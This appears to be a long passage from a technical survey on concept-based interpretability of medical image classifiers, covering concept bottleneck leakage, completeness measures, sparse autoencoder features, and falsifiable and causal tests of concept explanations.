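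More recent work also links the loss of accuracy to the choice of concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the concept set as the basic limit on combining accuracy with interpretability. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that models with side channels can become much less accurate when they must rely on the concepts alone. Developers therefore have to measure the loss for each task, for example with a completeness score, which estimates how much of a network's performance a set of concepts can recover.

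The two-step skin method seems to improve accuracy, but its reported results are harder to interpret. The preprint *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (2024) reports balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and naevi classified correctly. With example cases in the prompt, the best combination reached 85.1%, 79.8% and 75.0% on three collections, against 70.1%, 77.6% and 70.8% for a standard bottleneck. The 77.6% looks wrong, because the bottleneck's reported shares on that collection, 69.3% and 89.5%, average 79.4%. That would reduce the two-step method's lead there to 0.4 percentage points.

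Patrício and colleagues did not train an unrestricted network for comparison, but they did test the image-text models on direct diagnosis, without concepts. ExpLICD, the model in the best combination, did much worse without concepts, scoring 47% to 55%. MONET did better without them, scoring 83.4%, 71.8% and 65.0%, compared with at most 67.2%, 67.9% and 61.0% when a language model diagnosed from its concept scores.

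On HAM10000, replacing all of MONET's findings with the recorded labels raised balanced accuracy from 61% to 80% with one language model, but only from 53.5% to 58% with another. Both models received the same correct findings, so the second must have drawn poor conclusions from them. A language model is also far harder to follow than a weighted sum, so the method makes the first step clearer but the second more opaque.

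### How scores carry more than their concept

High accuracy does not show that the named concepts are sufficient for diagnosis if their scores also contain other information. Concept leakage occurs when scores that are supposed to represent only a concept also carry extra information about the diagnosis.

Imagine a network that distinguishes two equally common joint diseases, A and B. Every patient has a bone spur. The network gives "bone spur present" a score of 0.90 in patients with A and 0.95 in patients with B, and its last layer computes

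z = 100 × (score − 0.925)

The result is −2.5 for A and 2.5 for B, so the sign of z always gives the right diagnosis. Both scores correctly indicate a spur, but having a spur doesn't distinguish the two diseases. Rounding both scores to 1 makes z 7.5 for every patient, so the network always answers B and is right half the time.

Leakage also makes corrections unsafe. A radiologist reviewing a patient with disease A might agree that there is a spur and raise its score from 0.90 to 1. The diagnosis would then switch to B, although she had only confirmed a finding the network had already scored as likely. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that corrections can reduce accuracy in leaky models. Leakage may be why corrections failed in the joint knee model with the small λ.

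Margeloiu and colleagues found strong leakage on the same knee X-rays when they trained models with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck. Predictors given the radiologists' value for that concept had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so a single score meant to describe one bone spur, for example, carried almost enough information to match the ordinary network.

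They concluded that sequential and independent training gave about the same results as the recorded concept. But in their figures, the sequential model did better than the recorded concept in nine of ten cases, by 0.02 to 0.09. Some of this advantage may arise because a continuous score can describe the finding more finely than a radiologist's coarse rating.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even if the first part of the network is trained without the diagnosis. They trained this part to recognise handwritten 4s and 5s, using only images of other digits. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using the first part's scores for 4 and 5. The correct label for both concepts was "no" for every image, so the labels could not distinguish odd from even, but the second network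 was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The score for 4, for example, depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it preserves information about the digit's shape.

Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the right answer depended on three unrelated properties, but the bottleneck had scores for only two. Predicting from the true values of those two gave an AUROC of 0.875, while joint training reached 0.999 by encoding information about the third property in the two scores. They conclude that a "tremor" score that predicts Parkinson's disease well does not show that tremor itself predicts it.

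### Measuring leakage

The simplest test compares accuracies. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. In the example with diseases A and B, leakage is 50 percentage points (100% minus 50%). *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the label, adds the others one by one, and checks at each stage whether the predicted concept scores are more useful than the true ones.

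Other measures use mutual information, as probing studies do. For a score s, the true concept c and the diagnosis y, *CBM-Bench* (2026) computes

leakage = max(0, [I(s; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

and averages the result over all concepts. In the bone spur example, y has 1 bit of uncertainty, the score removes all of it and the true concept removes none, so leakage is 1. After rounding it is 0. The subtraction can hide leakage, however. If a network misreads many spurs, its score loses legitimate information about the disease, and an equal amount of leaked information would bring the measure back to 0. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids this by measuring how much the scores add once the yes-or-no concepts are known:

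I(y; s | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | s, c)

These quantities are hard to estimate. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their information measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it. They validated the measure mainly on synthetic data.

A low leakage value can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.002 for an energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and labels fit together. The second value is low because that model predicts the label from the image, so its diagnosis does not depend on the concept scores.

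### Remedies and what they cost

Rounding concept scores to 0 or 1, which researchers call using hard concepts, is the most direct remedy for leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), it brought accuracy back to about 50% on artificial data whose concepts were useless by design. But rounding turns both 0.51 and 0.99 into 1, so the last layer can no longer use information about doubt or severity. It also doesn't always stop leakage. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 combinations, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about the images.

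Independent training keeps the last layer from learning to exploit small differences between scores, because that layer receives only doctors' labels during training. Margeloiu and colleagues think it may be the only one of the three training methods that achieves the purpose of bottleneck models. On the bird photographs, its error was 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training, but some of the joint model's advantage may have come from leakage.

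Side channels let the missing information reach the diagnosis openly, but they also weaken corrections. If a radiologist sets the spur score to 0, the side channel may still respond to whatever looked like a spur. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the drawback as reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that their side channel intervenes only when the concept-based prediction is wrong. But in those cases a clinician would particularly want an explanation, and the concepts cannot provide one.

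Some newer designs leak more than the standard one. Concept embedding models replace each score with a list of numbers to improve accuracy, and *Measuring What Matters* measures their leakage at 0.098, nearly twice the standard bottleneck's. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports no sign of leakage in a design that models how concepts depend on each other. One of its tests scrambles the concepts to see whether accuracy falls to chance, as it should if the model relies on their meaning. Models that take their scores from a general image-text model leaked strongly. The tests used small everyday photographs, so they provide little evidence of how well the new design would work with an incomplete list of medical findings.

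Leakage can still be useful to researchers. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if unrounded scores predict a disease much better than rounded ones, the concept list may need revising. For example, experts might split "bone spur" into small and large spurs, each with its own label.

### Whether the important concepts are in the image

The concept that contributes most to a bottleneck model's prediction can also be absent from the image. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested post-hoc bottlenecks on photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 concepts. They ranked the concepts by multiplying each concept's score by its weight for the predicted species. The top-ranked concept was present in only 49% of the test images, and in 55% of those that the model classified correctly. For an American redstart, which has a black throat,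 the top-ranked concept was "white throat".

Part of this may be legitimate, because an absent feature can be good evidence. A radiologist may rule out severe arthritis because there are no bone spurs. Similarly, a low score for "white throat" combined with a negative weight would count in favour of the redstart, and the benchmark would treat that as an error. A user who sees only the words "white throat" would still be misled, so the display needs to show whether the model relied on a feature's presence or absence.

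Concept scores also often came from the wrong part of the image. Aysel and colleagues mapped where each score came from and marked the most active twelfth of the image. For the top-ranked concept, that area contained the centre of the relevant body part in only 13% of cases. Even the most active half of the image missed it in 41%. The benchmark does not cover medical images, and the researchers expect traditional bottlenecks with labels for every image to do better. However, Margeloiu and colleagues found a similar problem in bottlenecks with concept labels, where saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird even after independent training.

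## Learned features that medicine has no name for

Concept vectors and bottleneck models both start from a list of concepts drawn up by people. Even if every concept is correctly linked to the network, the list may account for only part of what the network does. The rest could be noise, a shortcut such as relying on surgical ink, or a sign of disease that no doctor has described.

### How much the listed concepts recover

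Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020) proposed a completeness score in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. A researcher first reduces a layer's activations to one score per concept. She then trains a small network to turn these scores back into activations, passes the result through the rest of the original network and measures the accuracy:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts alone − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

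Suppose a network that separates healthy from diseased eyes is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 78% of the time. Completeness is then (78 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.7, so the concepts recover 70% of the network's advantage over guessing.

The missing 30% may come from a familiar lesion that the list omits, or from vectors that represent the listed lesions badly, rather than from features unknown to medicine. A score of 1 would not show that the concepts are meaningful. In a layer with two units, any two vectors that aren't parallel preserve all the information, even if neither corresponds to anything in the eye. Two models with equal accuracy can also make different decisions. If each is right about 90 of 100 patients, they may disagree about as many as 20.

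Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, avoid the last problem by comparing outputs directly. They describe a set of concepts as an encoder, which turns activations into concept values, and a decoder, which turns the values back into activations. They then define three errors, each a root mean square over many inputs:

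- The reconstruction error R is the difference between the original activations and the decoded ones.
- The fidelity error F is the difference between the network's original output and its output from the decoded activations.
- The completeness error C is the smallest difference from the original output that any predictor could achieve using the concept values.

The errors always satisfy

C ≤ F ≤ L × R

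where L is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the activations. If the output is 3a₁ + 4a₂, for example, L is 5. A reconstruction error of 0.1 then guarantees a fidelity error of at most 0.5. The real error may be much smaller, because a change in the direction (0.8, −0.6) leaves this output as it was.

The framework also shows that the concepts' separate contributions add up to the prediction if every step from the concept values to the output is linear. If instead the score is a haemorrhage value times a microaneurysm value, and both are 1, setting either to 0 lowers the score by 1. The two contributions then add up to 2, although the score is 1.

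These guarantees concern information and don't ensure that anyone can interpret the variables. An encoder and decoder that reproduce the activations perfectly have a completeness error of 0 even if nobody can say what any of their variables stands for.

### Information that clinicians had not noticed

Medical images contain information that doctors had overlooked and networks can use. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained networks on data from 284,335 patients. One network distinguished men's eyes from women's with an AUROC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists had not known this was possible. The network's saliency maps did little to explain how it did so, since they mostly highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula (the area responsible for sharp central vision), which are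 landmarks of any retina.

In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) tested their network on photographs from another hospital. It predicted sex correctly for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula. The researchers suggest that the fovea matters for the prediction, but disease could also make a photograph harder to classify for other reasons, such as blur.

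In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues went on to test specific differences between men's and women's eyes. They looked at visualisations of a sex classifier and wrote down 14 hypotheses. Nine held in a separate set of photographs, and five of those held again in a third set. In men, the retinal vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper quadrant nearest the temple. The area around the optic disc was also darker. The study found these differences in the eyes, but it didn't establish that the network relies on any of them.

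The result for race has been harder to explain. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms, although radiologists know of no way to read race from such images. When the researchers tested the obvious explanations, body mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases and breast density each reached 0.61. Clipping the brightest pixels, which removes much of the information about bone density, made little difference. The networks also succeeded on images of different parts of the body, and on images so heavily filtered that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

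Testing candidates in this way can rule out only those that someone has thought of, and a signal may consist of many weak differences. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (Lotter, 2024) provides a partial explanation. The way hospitals took and processed the radiographs affected the networks' predictions of race, partly because these practices differed between groups of patients in the data. Some of the signal may therefore come from how the images were produced rather than from an unknown property of the body.

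### Finding features before naming them

Several methods find patterns in the network first, and people name them afterwards, which reverses the usual order. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) cut images into segments, grouped segments with similar activations into clusters, and used each cluster as a set of examples for TCAV. This removes the need for labels, but it puts each segment in only one cluster, even though a small area of retina can show a haemorrhage, a vessel and poor lighting at once.

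People also have to recognise what the items in a cluster have in common or what a picture shows. In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, four pathologists annotated generated images and maps of what a pathology model represents. The maps had coherent regions for broad groups of tissue and cancer. The pathologists' annotations varied more for cancers that look alike, so names are probably least reliable for the distinctions that pathologists also find hardest.

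Counterfactual images make a learned feature easier to recognise by showing it change. A generative model alters an image as little as possible until the classifier's answer changes, and doctors describe the difference between the two versions in their own words. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) did this with dermatologists and five classifiers of skin lesions. The dermatologists saw changes in the pattern of pigment, which they use themselves to recognise melanoma. They also saw changes in the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, neither of which should affect a diagnosis.

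The dermatologists didn't need a list of concepts, so they could report something no researcher had thought to test. However, a generator learns which features tend to occur together, so it may change several when the classifier responds to only one. The descriptions also cover only changes that a dermatologist notices and has words for.

The features that people name may not belong to the diagnostic network. Vats, Pedersen and Mohammed (2023), in *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging*, trained an image generator on 200,000 pictures from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. They extracted 512 directions from the generator and showed a gastroenterologist images for each. Five directions corresponded to signs of disease: mild inflammation, severe inflammation, changes in blood vessels, ulcers and polyps. A separate network matches an abnormal image to the closest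 of these five, regardless of what led the classifier to call it abnormal.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder works on the network's own activations, and it allows several patterns to be present at once. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use a standard version. If a is the list of activations and h the list of feature values, it computes

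h = max(0, E(a − c) + b)

â = Dh + c

where E and D are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and â is the reconstruction. Each column of D is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises the total feature activity. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

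Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features could together reproduce the activations (1.2, 1.6) exactly with values of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third feature could do so alone with a value of 2. Training favours using the third feature alone because the penalty is lower.

An autoencoder that favours descriptions with fewer active features can merge findings that usually occur together into one feature, even when separate features would be more accurate. For an eye with both microaneurysms and haemorrhages, it might activate one combined feature instead of one for each. A pathologist who looked at that feature's strongest examples might then name it after the more obvious finding.

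Many newer versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest feature values. In either case, the researcher chooses the number of features, so it is not a count of the concepts in the network. Witte and colleagues, for example, chose an expansion factor of 5, which turned 768 activations into 3,840 features. Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can also learn different features.

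Some features have no medical name because they have nothing to do with medicine. Witte and colleagues used pairs of images of the same prostate tissue, prepared or digitised under two protocols. They trained a simple classifier to identify the protocol from the features, then set the features with the largest weights in that classifier to zero. After this change, a model that predicted whether the cancer would return worked better on images from other protocols.

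### Where the names come from

An autoencoder finds features but does not label them, and researchers in 2026 tried different ways of doing so. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) showed pathologists the tissue patches that activated a feature most, along with generated images in which the feature became gradually stronger. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) also generated images from features, but to change a classifier's answer across a whole slide. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) had MedGemma, a medical AI model that reads images and text, name the features. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) matched features with cell types identified by gene activity. In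 *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) continued training their autoencoder on tissue that pathologists had outlined, which gave certain features names.

| Study | Training images | Features | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues | Over 120 million patches, 32 types of cancer | About 10,000 in regular use | Pathologists' judgment; gene activity in the same tissue |
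| Qin and colleagues | 141.1 million tiles, 32 groups of cancer patients | 12,288 | Six pathologists judged the generated images without knowing which method had made them |
| Wesp and colleagues | CT and MRI slices from a collection of 909,873 | 8,192 for each of two models | A second run of MedGemma chose between descriptions |
| Vilars and colleagues | 1.29 million patches, 13 organs | 3,000 groups of features for each of 11 models | Gene activity for 52 types of cell |
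| Zafeiriou and colleagues | 4,048 prostate biopsies, then 812 outlined tissue samples | 2,048, of which 69 have names | Outlines by other pathologists, including images from another hospital |

Blinded expert judgments have been encouraging. In *Histoscope*, two pathologists judged that 82% of the image sets they saw showed a single concept, including all 50 that the software had classified that way. But a set can have one obvious theme even if the feature also responds to other things, especially if the set contains only the feature's strongest examples.

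The experiments with generated images in *SCALE* have a different limitation. They show that the edits affect the classifier, but not that a feature's name covers everything that changed in the image. The pathologists judged the images more plausible than those of competing methods in 91.7% of comparisons, and making the chosen features stronger moved the classifier towards the intended answer. Editing about 6% of the tissue tiles was enough to change its answer for colon tissue from "normal" to "tumour". Changing a head and neck cancer from "no papillomavirus" to "papillomavirus" was much harder, with the probability reaching only about 0.7 after every tile had changed.

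The test of MedGemma's names was weaker. MedGemma described the 100 features from each model that seemed most specific to certain organs, using five images per feature. A second run was given the same images and had to pick the right description out of five. It chose correctly for 83 features of a general image model and 70 of a biomedical one, while guessing would be right for about 20. Because the second run used the same images, the test doesn't show whether a description would predict the feature's response to new ones. The collection also excluded diseased patients, so the features described body regions, scan types and patient characteristics, not signs of disease. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), an earlier project on chest X-rays, could use text paired with the images.

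Wesp and colleagues included a network with random weights as a control. An autoencoder reproduced up to 91.5% of the variation in this network's activations, but the resulting features were much worse at identifying organs than those from trained networks. Low reconstruction error, which bounds completeness in the framework by Kůr and colleagues, therefore doesn't indicate that the features are worth naming.

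Gene activity is a more independent check on a feature than a description of the same pictures. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024) had already found strong correlations between single features and counts of plasma cells and lymphocytes. Vilars and colleagues used tissue with a record of where each gene was active. For each cell type, they looked for the group of features that most closely tracked its marker genes, and lowered the score if the group also tracked other cell types. Eight pathology models scored between 0.299 and 0.371, while three models trained on everyday images scored between 0.214 and 0.232.

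The gap suggests that the pathology models learned something about cells. The everyday models' scores are also a reason for caution, because a search through 3,000 groups will find a partial match for almost anything. Of the 52 cell types, 31 were immune cells, and the benchmark left out common cells such as fibroblasts because the gene measurements did not include their main markers.

### A sign that already had a name

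Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues report what looks like a new medical discovery. They examined a model that uses ordinary tissue slides to predict whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which helps determine the choice of drug. The two features that most influenced its predictions both showed "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the hollow centre of a gland. Across 530 patients, the features' correlations with the mutation were 0.19 and 0.33, so the stronger feature accounted for about 11% of the variation.

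The researchers call hobnailing a previously unrecognised biomarker of EGFR mutations, but Ninomiya, Hiramatsu and colleagues had reported a link between these mutations and the hobnail cell type in *Lung Cancer* in 2009. The earlier report makes it more likely that the feature is real, but it weakens the evidence that the method can find signs medicine has no name for, since pathologists had already named the feature and linked it to the mutations.

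Prostate cancer grading gives a better idea of how much of what a network learns can remain unnamed. Pathologists grade the cancer by the arrangement of its glands, in patterns from 3 to 5. Zafeiriou and colleagues set the named features for each pattern to zero and counted how many areas their grading network still assigned to that pattern. The count fell by 98% for pattern 3 and 90% for pattern 5, but by only 49% for pattern 4. Removing random sets of unnamed features changed the counts far less. These sets matched the named ones in size and in how often the features were active, but not in how strongly, so activation strength may explain part of the difference.

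The network therefore still made about half of its pattern 4 calls without any of the features named for that pattern. Some of the remaining evidence may be familiar, such as glands that resemble the kidney's filtering units. These belong to pattern 4, but the outlines contained too few of them for the researchers to name features for them. The rest could be shortcuts or unfamiliar arrangements of tissue, and the removal test can't distinguish between them. The test also doesn't measure completeness. The network can hardly recognise pattern 3 without its 16 features, but those features might not be enough on their own.

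### Whether people could learn the missing concepts

Boge argues that a network may make predictions that scientists lack the concepts to understand. On his account, scientists have to decide what the input and output mean, work out what the network has learned to represent, and then use background knowledge to connect that to a mechanism. The last two steps are easiest when scientists already know what to look for.

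He illustrates this with an experiment in particle physics. Researchers removed information about a particle's mass from the data, and in one case the network could no longer tell the particle's traces from the background. The network had therefore relied on the mass, but physicists already had the concept they needed, as with the damped pendulum.

Boge expects the gap between discovery and understanding to be greatest when exploratory research using a model trained without labels produces an unexpected finding that requires radically new concepts. Such concepts can take a long time to develop. Michael Faraday, for example, needed about two decades to fully work out the idea of magnetic lines of force. Boge does not claim that science must get stuck in this way, but he thinks it plausibly could in the near future.

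Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a more hopeful view. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new cases. A network can generalise only by using regularities in the data, and regularities can be described more briefly than by listing every case. Good explanations are also short descriptions of many cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that brevity is not enough, because a compressed computer file is also short but reading it doesn't help anyone understand the data. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the principle is true, which is a reason to hope that it is true but not evidence for it.

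Some evidence comes from teaching people directly. Delavari and colleagues trained 26 ophthalmologists to look for the retinal differences between men and women. Before the training, they did no better than chance at telling a person's sex from the retina, and afterwards they did significantly better. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four then matched AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions.

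Both experiments count against the idea that a network's features are generally beyond human perception. They are less relevant to Boge's most difficult case. The ophthalmologists learned to notice longer vessels and a darker area around the optic disc, which any eye doctor could already describe. They did not need a new concept or learn why men's vessels have more branches.

The disagreement is partly about whether, in Räz's terms, learning a concept means learning only its extension or also its meaning. Good training images might be enough to learn the extension, even of an autoencoder feature identified only by a number, but they are only a starting point for learning its meaning. Doctors often work without the full meaning for a long time. They have used clubbed fingers as a sign of lung disease since antiquity, long before anyone could explain how the lungs affect the fingertips. A pathologist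 could similarly use an unnamed feature as a sign of disease without knowing its full meaning.

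## Testing whether a concept link is true

A name for an internal variable is a hypothesis, whether researchers chose it before searching the network or pathologists supplied it afterwards. The easiest check is for a pathologist to look at the image again and see whether a variable named "tumour" highlights tumour. But if the tumour is also the brightest part of the image, this check can't distinguish a variable that detects tumour from one that responds to bright pixels, because both would highlight the same area.

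More images help only if someone can tell which tissue is cancerous without relying on those same images. Boge and Mosig point out that an image of tissue contains no molecular evidence, such as the mutations that make a tumour grow. But the tissue itself usually still exists, and researchers can examine it by another method.

### A hypothesis about the tissue

Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Falsifiable Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, build this kind of test into their definition of an explanation. A network receives data x and produces a diagnosis y and a second output h that people can interpret, such as a map. A falsifiable explanation is a hypothesis that connects h to the patient sample x came from and that further experiments can test. Because the hypothesis is about the tissue and not the picture, it predicts the results of experiments that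 nobody has done yet.

In a stronger version, the network computes y from h alone, so the diagnosis has to depend on whatever h tracks. The weaker version allows h to come from a separate procedure, as a saliency map does, so h could mark tumour perfectly without the diagnosis depending on h.

Schuhmacher and colleagues applied the stronger version to bowel cancer:

1. A microscope records an infrared image of a thin slice of unstained tissue. Every pixel has 427 values, which reflect the chemical composition of the tissue at that point. People cannot read such an image by eye.
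2. A network turns each patch of 256 by 256 pixels into an activation map, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
3. The network averages the map over the tissue in the patch and converts the average, q, into a score for cancer.
4. The researchers state the hypothesis that activation marks tumour and the tissue associated with it.
5. They stain the same slice with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard dyes in pathology. A pathologist outlines the tumour regions, and the researchers compare the outlines with the map.

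The fifth step is possible because infrared imaging leaves the tissue unaltered. The score in the third step is

q / 0.05 if q is at most 0.05

1 if q is between 0.05 and 0.95

(1 − q) / 0.05 if q is above 0.95

An average activation of 0.02 gives a score of 0.4, 0.3 gives 1, and 0.98 gives 0.4 again. The lower score at high activation discourages the network from marking the whole of every cancer patch. Training pushes all activation towards 0 in patches from healthy tissue. The network therefore learns to mark something that occurs only in the cancer samples, but the procedure does not guarantee that this is tumour.

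The study used 100 samples with tumour and 100 without, from 190 patients in a German registry. Half the samples served for training, a quarter for choosing the final version of the network and a quarter for testing. The staining experiment covered three slices from the test group. The researchers measured agreement with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area marked by the network + area outlined by the pathologist)

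The Dice score is 0 if the activated and outlined areas do not overlap and 1 if they are identical. It was above 0.5 for all three slices, which Schuhmacher and colleagues consider good agreement. They also report that the activated areas lay consistently inside the outlines, so the network marked hardly any healthy tissue. However, if one area lies entirely inside another, a Dice score of 0.5 means that it covers a third of the larger one, since 2 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.5. A score just above 0.5 could therefore mean that the network missed almost two thirds of the outlined tissue. The researchers attribute some of the mismatch to the outlines, because the slides required for infrared microscopy give poorer stained images.

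The result counts against any rival hypothesis under which the map should also have lit up in healthy muscle, glands or blood vessels. It is less informative about whether the map responds to tumour cells themselves, because the pathologist's outlines deliberately included surrounding tissue that may contain no tumour cells but does not occur in healthy samples. The staining was also not entirely new evidence, since a pathologist had already used stained sections to choose the training regions, each with at least 20% tumour-related tissue. However, the network never received any outlines.

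To test the same hypothesis more strictly, researchers could cut out the activated areas with a laser and sequence their DNA, which should contain more mutations than DNA from inactive areas. For X-rays and other scans, which show the patient rather than a tissue sample, the hypothesis might predict the result of a biopsy. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) looked at several recent pathology studies and found that researchers could have tested the explanations in this way but had not done so systematically.

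### How strongly a result favours one hypothesis

Despite the name "falsifiable explanation", one experiment rarely settles the matter. A Dice score of 0.5 neither proves nor refutes the tumour hypothesis, and any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary. Boge and Mosig therefore treat testing as a gradual competition between rival explanations. They use a measure of explanatory power that the philosopher Jonah Schupbach developed with Jan Sprenger:

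power = [P(H|E) − P(H|not E)] / [P(H|E) + P(H|not E)]

H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. P(H|E) is the probability of H if E occurs, and P(H|not E) is the probability of H if E does not occur. All the probabilities take earlier evidence into account. The measure is 1 if H explains E perfectly, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E.

Suppose the only two possibilities are that a variable tracks tumour or that it tracks bright pixels, and that they are equally likely at the start. E is the finding that activation coincides with the tumour regions in the stained slice. It has a probability of 0.9 if the variable tracks tumour and 0.1 if it tracks bright pixels. Then

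P(tumour|E) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

P(tumour|not E) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

The power of the tumour hypothesis is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8. For bright pixels, the two probabilities are swapped, so the power is −0.8.

These values depend on choosing tissue in which the two hypotheses predict different results. If tumours are usually bright, the probability that activation coincides with the stained tumour might be 0.6 even if the variable tracks brightness. The powers are then only 0.5 and −0.33. If the probability is 0.9 under both hypotheses, both powers are 0 and the staining cannot distinguish between them. Researchers who suspect that the variable tracks brightness therefore need slices with dark tumours or bright healthy tissue.

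High explanatory power also does not make a hypothesis probable. If the tumour hypothesis in the original example had started with a probability of 0.1, its explanatory power would rise to 0.95, but its probability after the experiment would be only 0.5. The calculation covers only the rival hypotheses that somebody has listed. A variable that tracked the tissue around a tumour would have passed the test by Schuhmacher and colleagues about as easily as one that tracked tumour cells, because the outlines contained both.

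### Editing a concept in the image

Staining can show what a variable tracks. Whether the diagnosis depends on it, which is one of the four parts of a full concept link, is a separate question for most networks. Researchers can test this by changing the concept and watching the output. The average difference is the causal concept effect:

effect = average score with the concept − average score without it

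Both averages must come from the same images, with the concept added or removed and everything else unchanged. The invented skin clinic described earlier shows why. Its doctors placed a ruler beside 180 of 200 malignant lesions and 40 of 800 benign ones. Suppose a network gives a score of 1 to any photograph with a ruler and 0 to any without. The average score is 0.90 for malignant lesions and 0.05 for benign ones, so a simple comparison suggests that malignancy raises the score by 0.85. But if someone edited each malignant lesion to look benign and left any ruler in place, no score would change, so the causal effect of malignancy is 0. Adding a ruler to a photograph without one would raise its score from 0 to 1, so the causal effect of the ruler is 1.

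Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, measure how often such an edit would change the network's decision, using the probability of sufficiency from the theory of causation. For example, this could be the probability that the network would have decided to refer if haemorrhage had been present, given that there was no haemorrhage and the network did not refer. Their framework combines the network with an image generator that makes the edits and a causal model of how the concepts influence one another.

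One test of the method used photographs of celebrities' faces and two networks, one that classifies people as young or old and another that classifies them as attractive or not. Among people whom the first network classified as young, grey hair was enough to change the answer in 32% of cases and glasses in 0.2%. The effect of grey hair was greater for men (58%) than for women (18%).

The results differed from the concepts' TCAV scores. For women of all ages classified as not attractive, arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995, the highest of any concept. Yet among the young women in that group, adding arched eyebrows changed the decision in only 3.4% of cases. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV vector may partly represent other features that accompany arched eyebrows. Both numbers could also be right, because a concept that always raises the class score slightly gets a high TCAV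 score even if the increase is almost never enough to change the decision.

An edit is informative only if the researchers know what it changed, and image generators tend to also change features that usually occur with the intended one. Bjøru and colleagues try to prevent this by training the generator with a separate classifier for each concept, but they checked the edits only by looking at the pictures. Researchers sometimes include side effects intentionally. Adding make-up changed the attractiveness decision in 41% of cases if the edit included its usual consequences, such as a nose that looks more pointed, and in 35% if it didn't. Researchers need the edit without those consequences to find out whether a network uses the concept itself.

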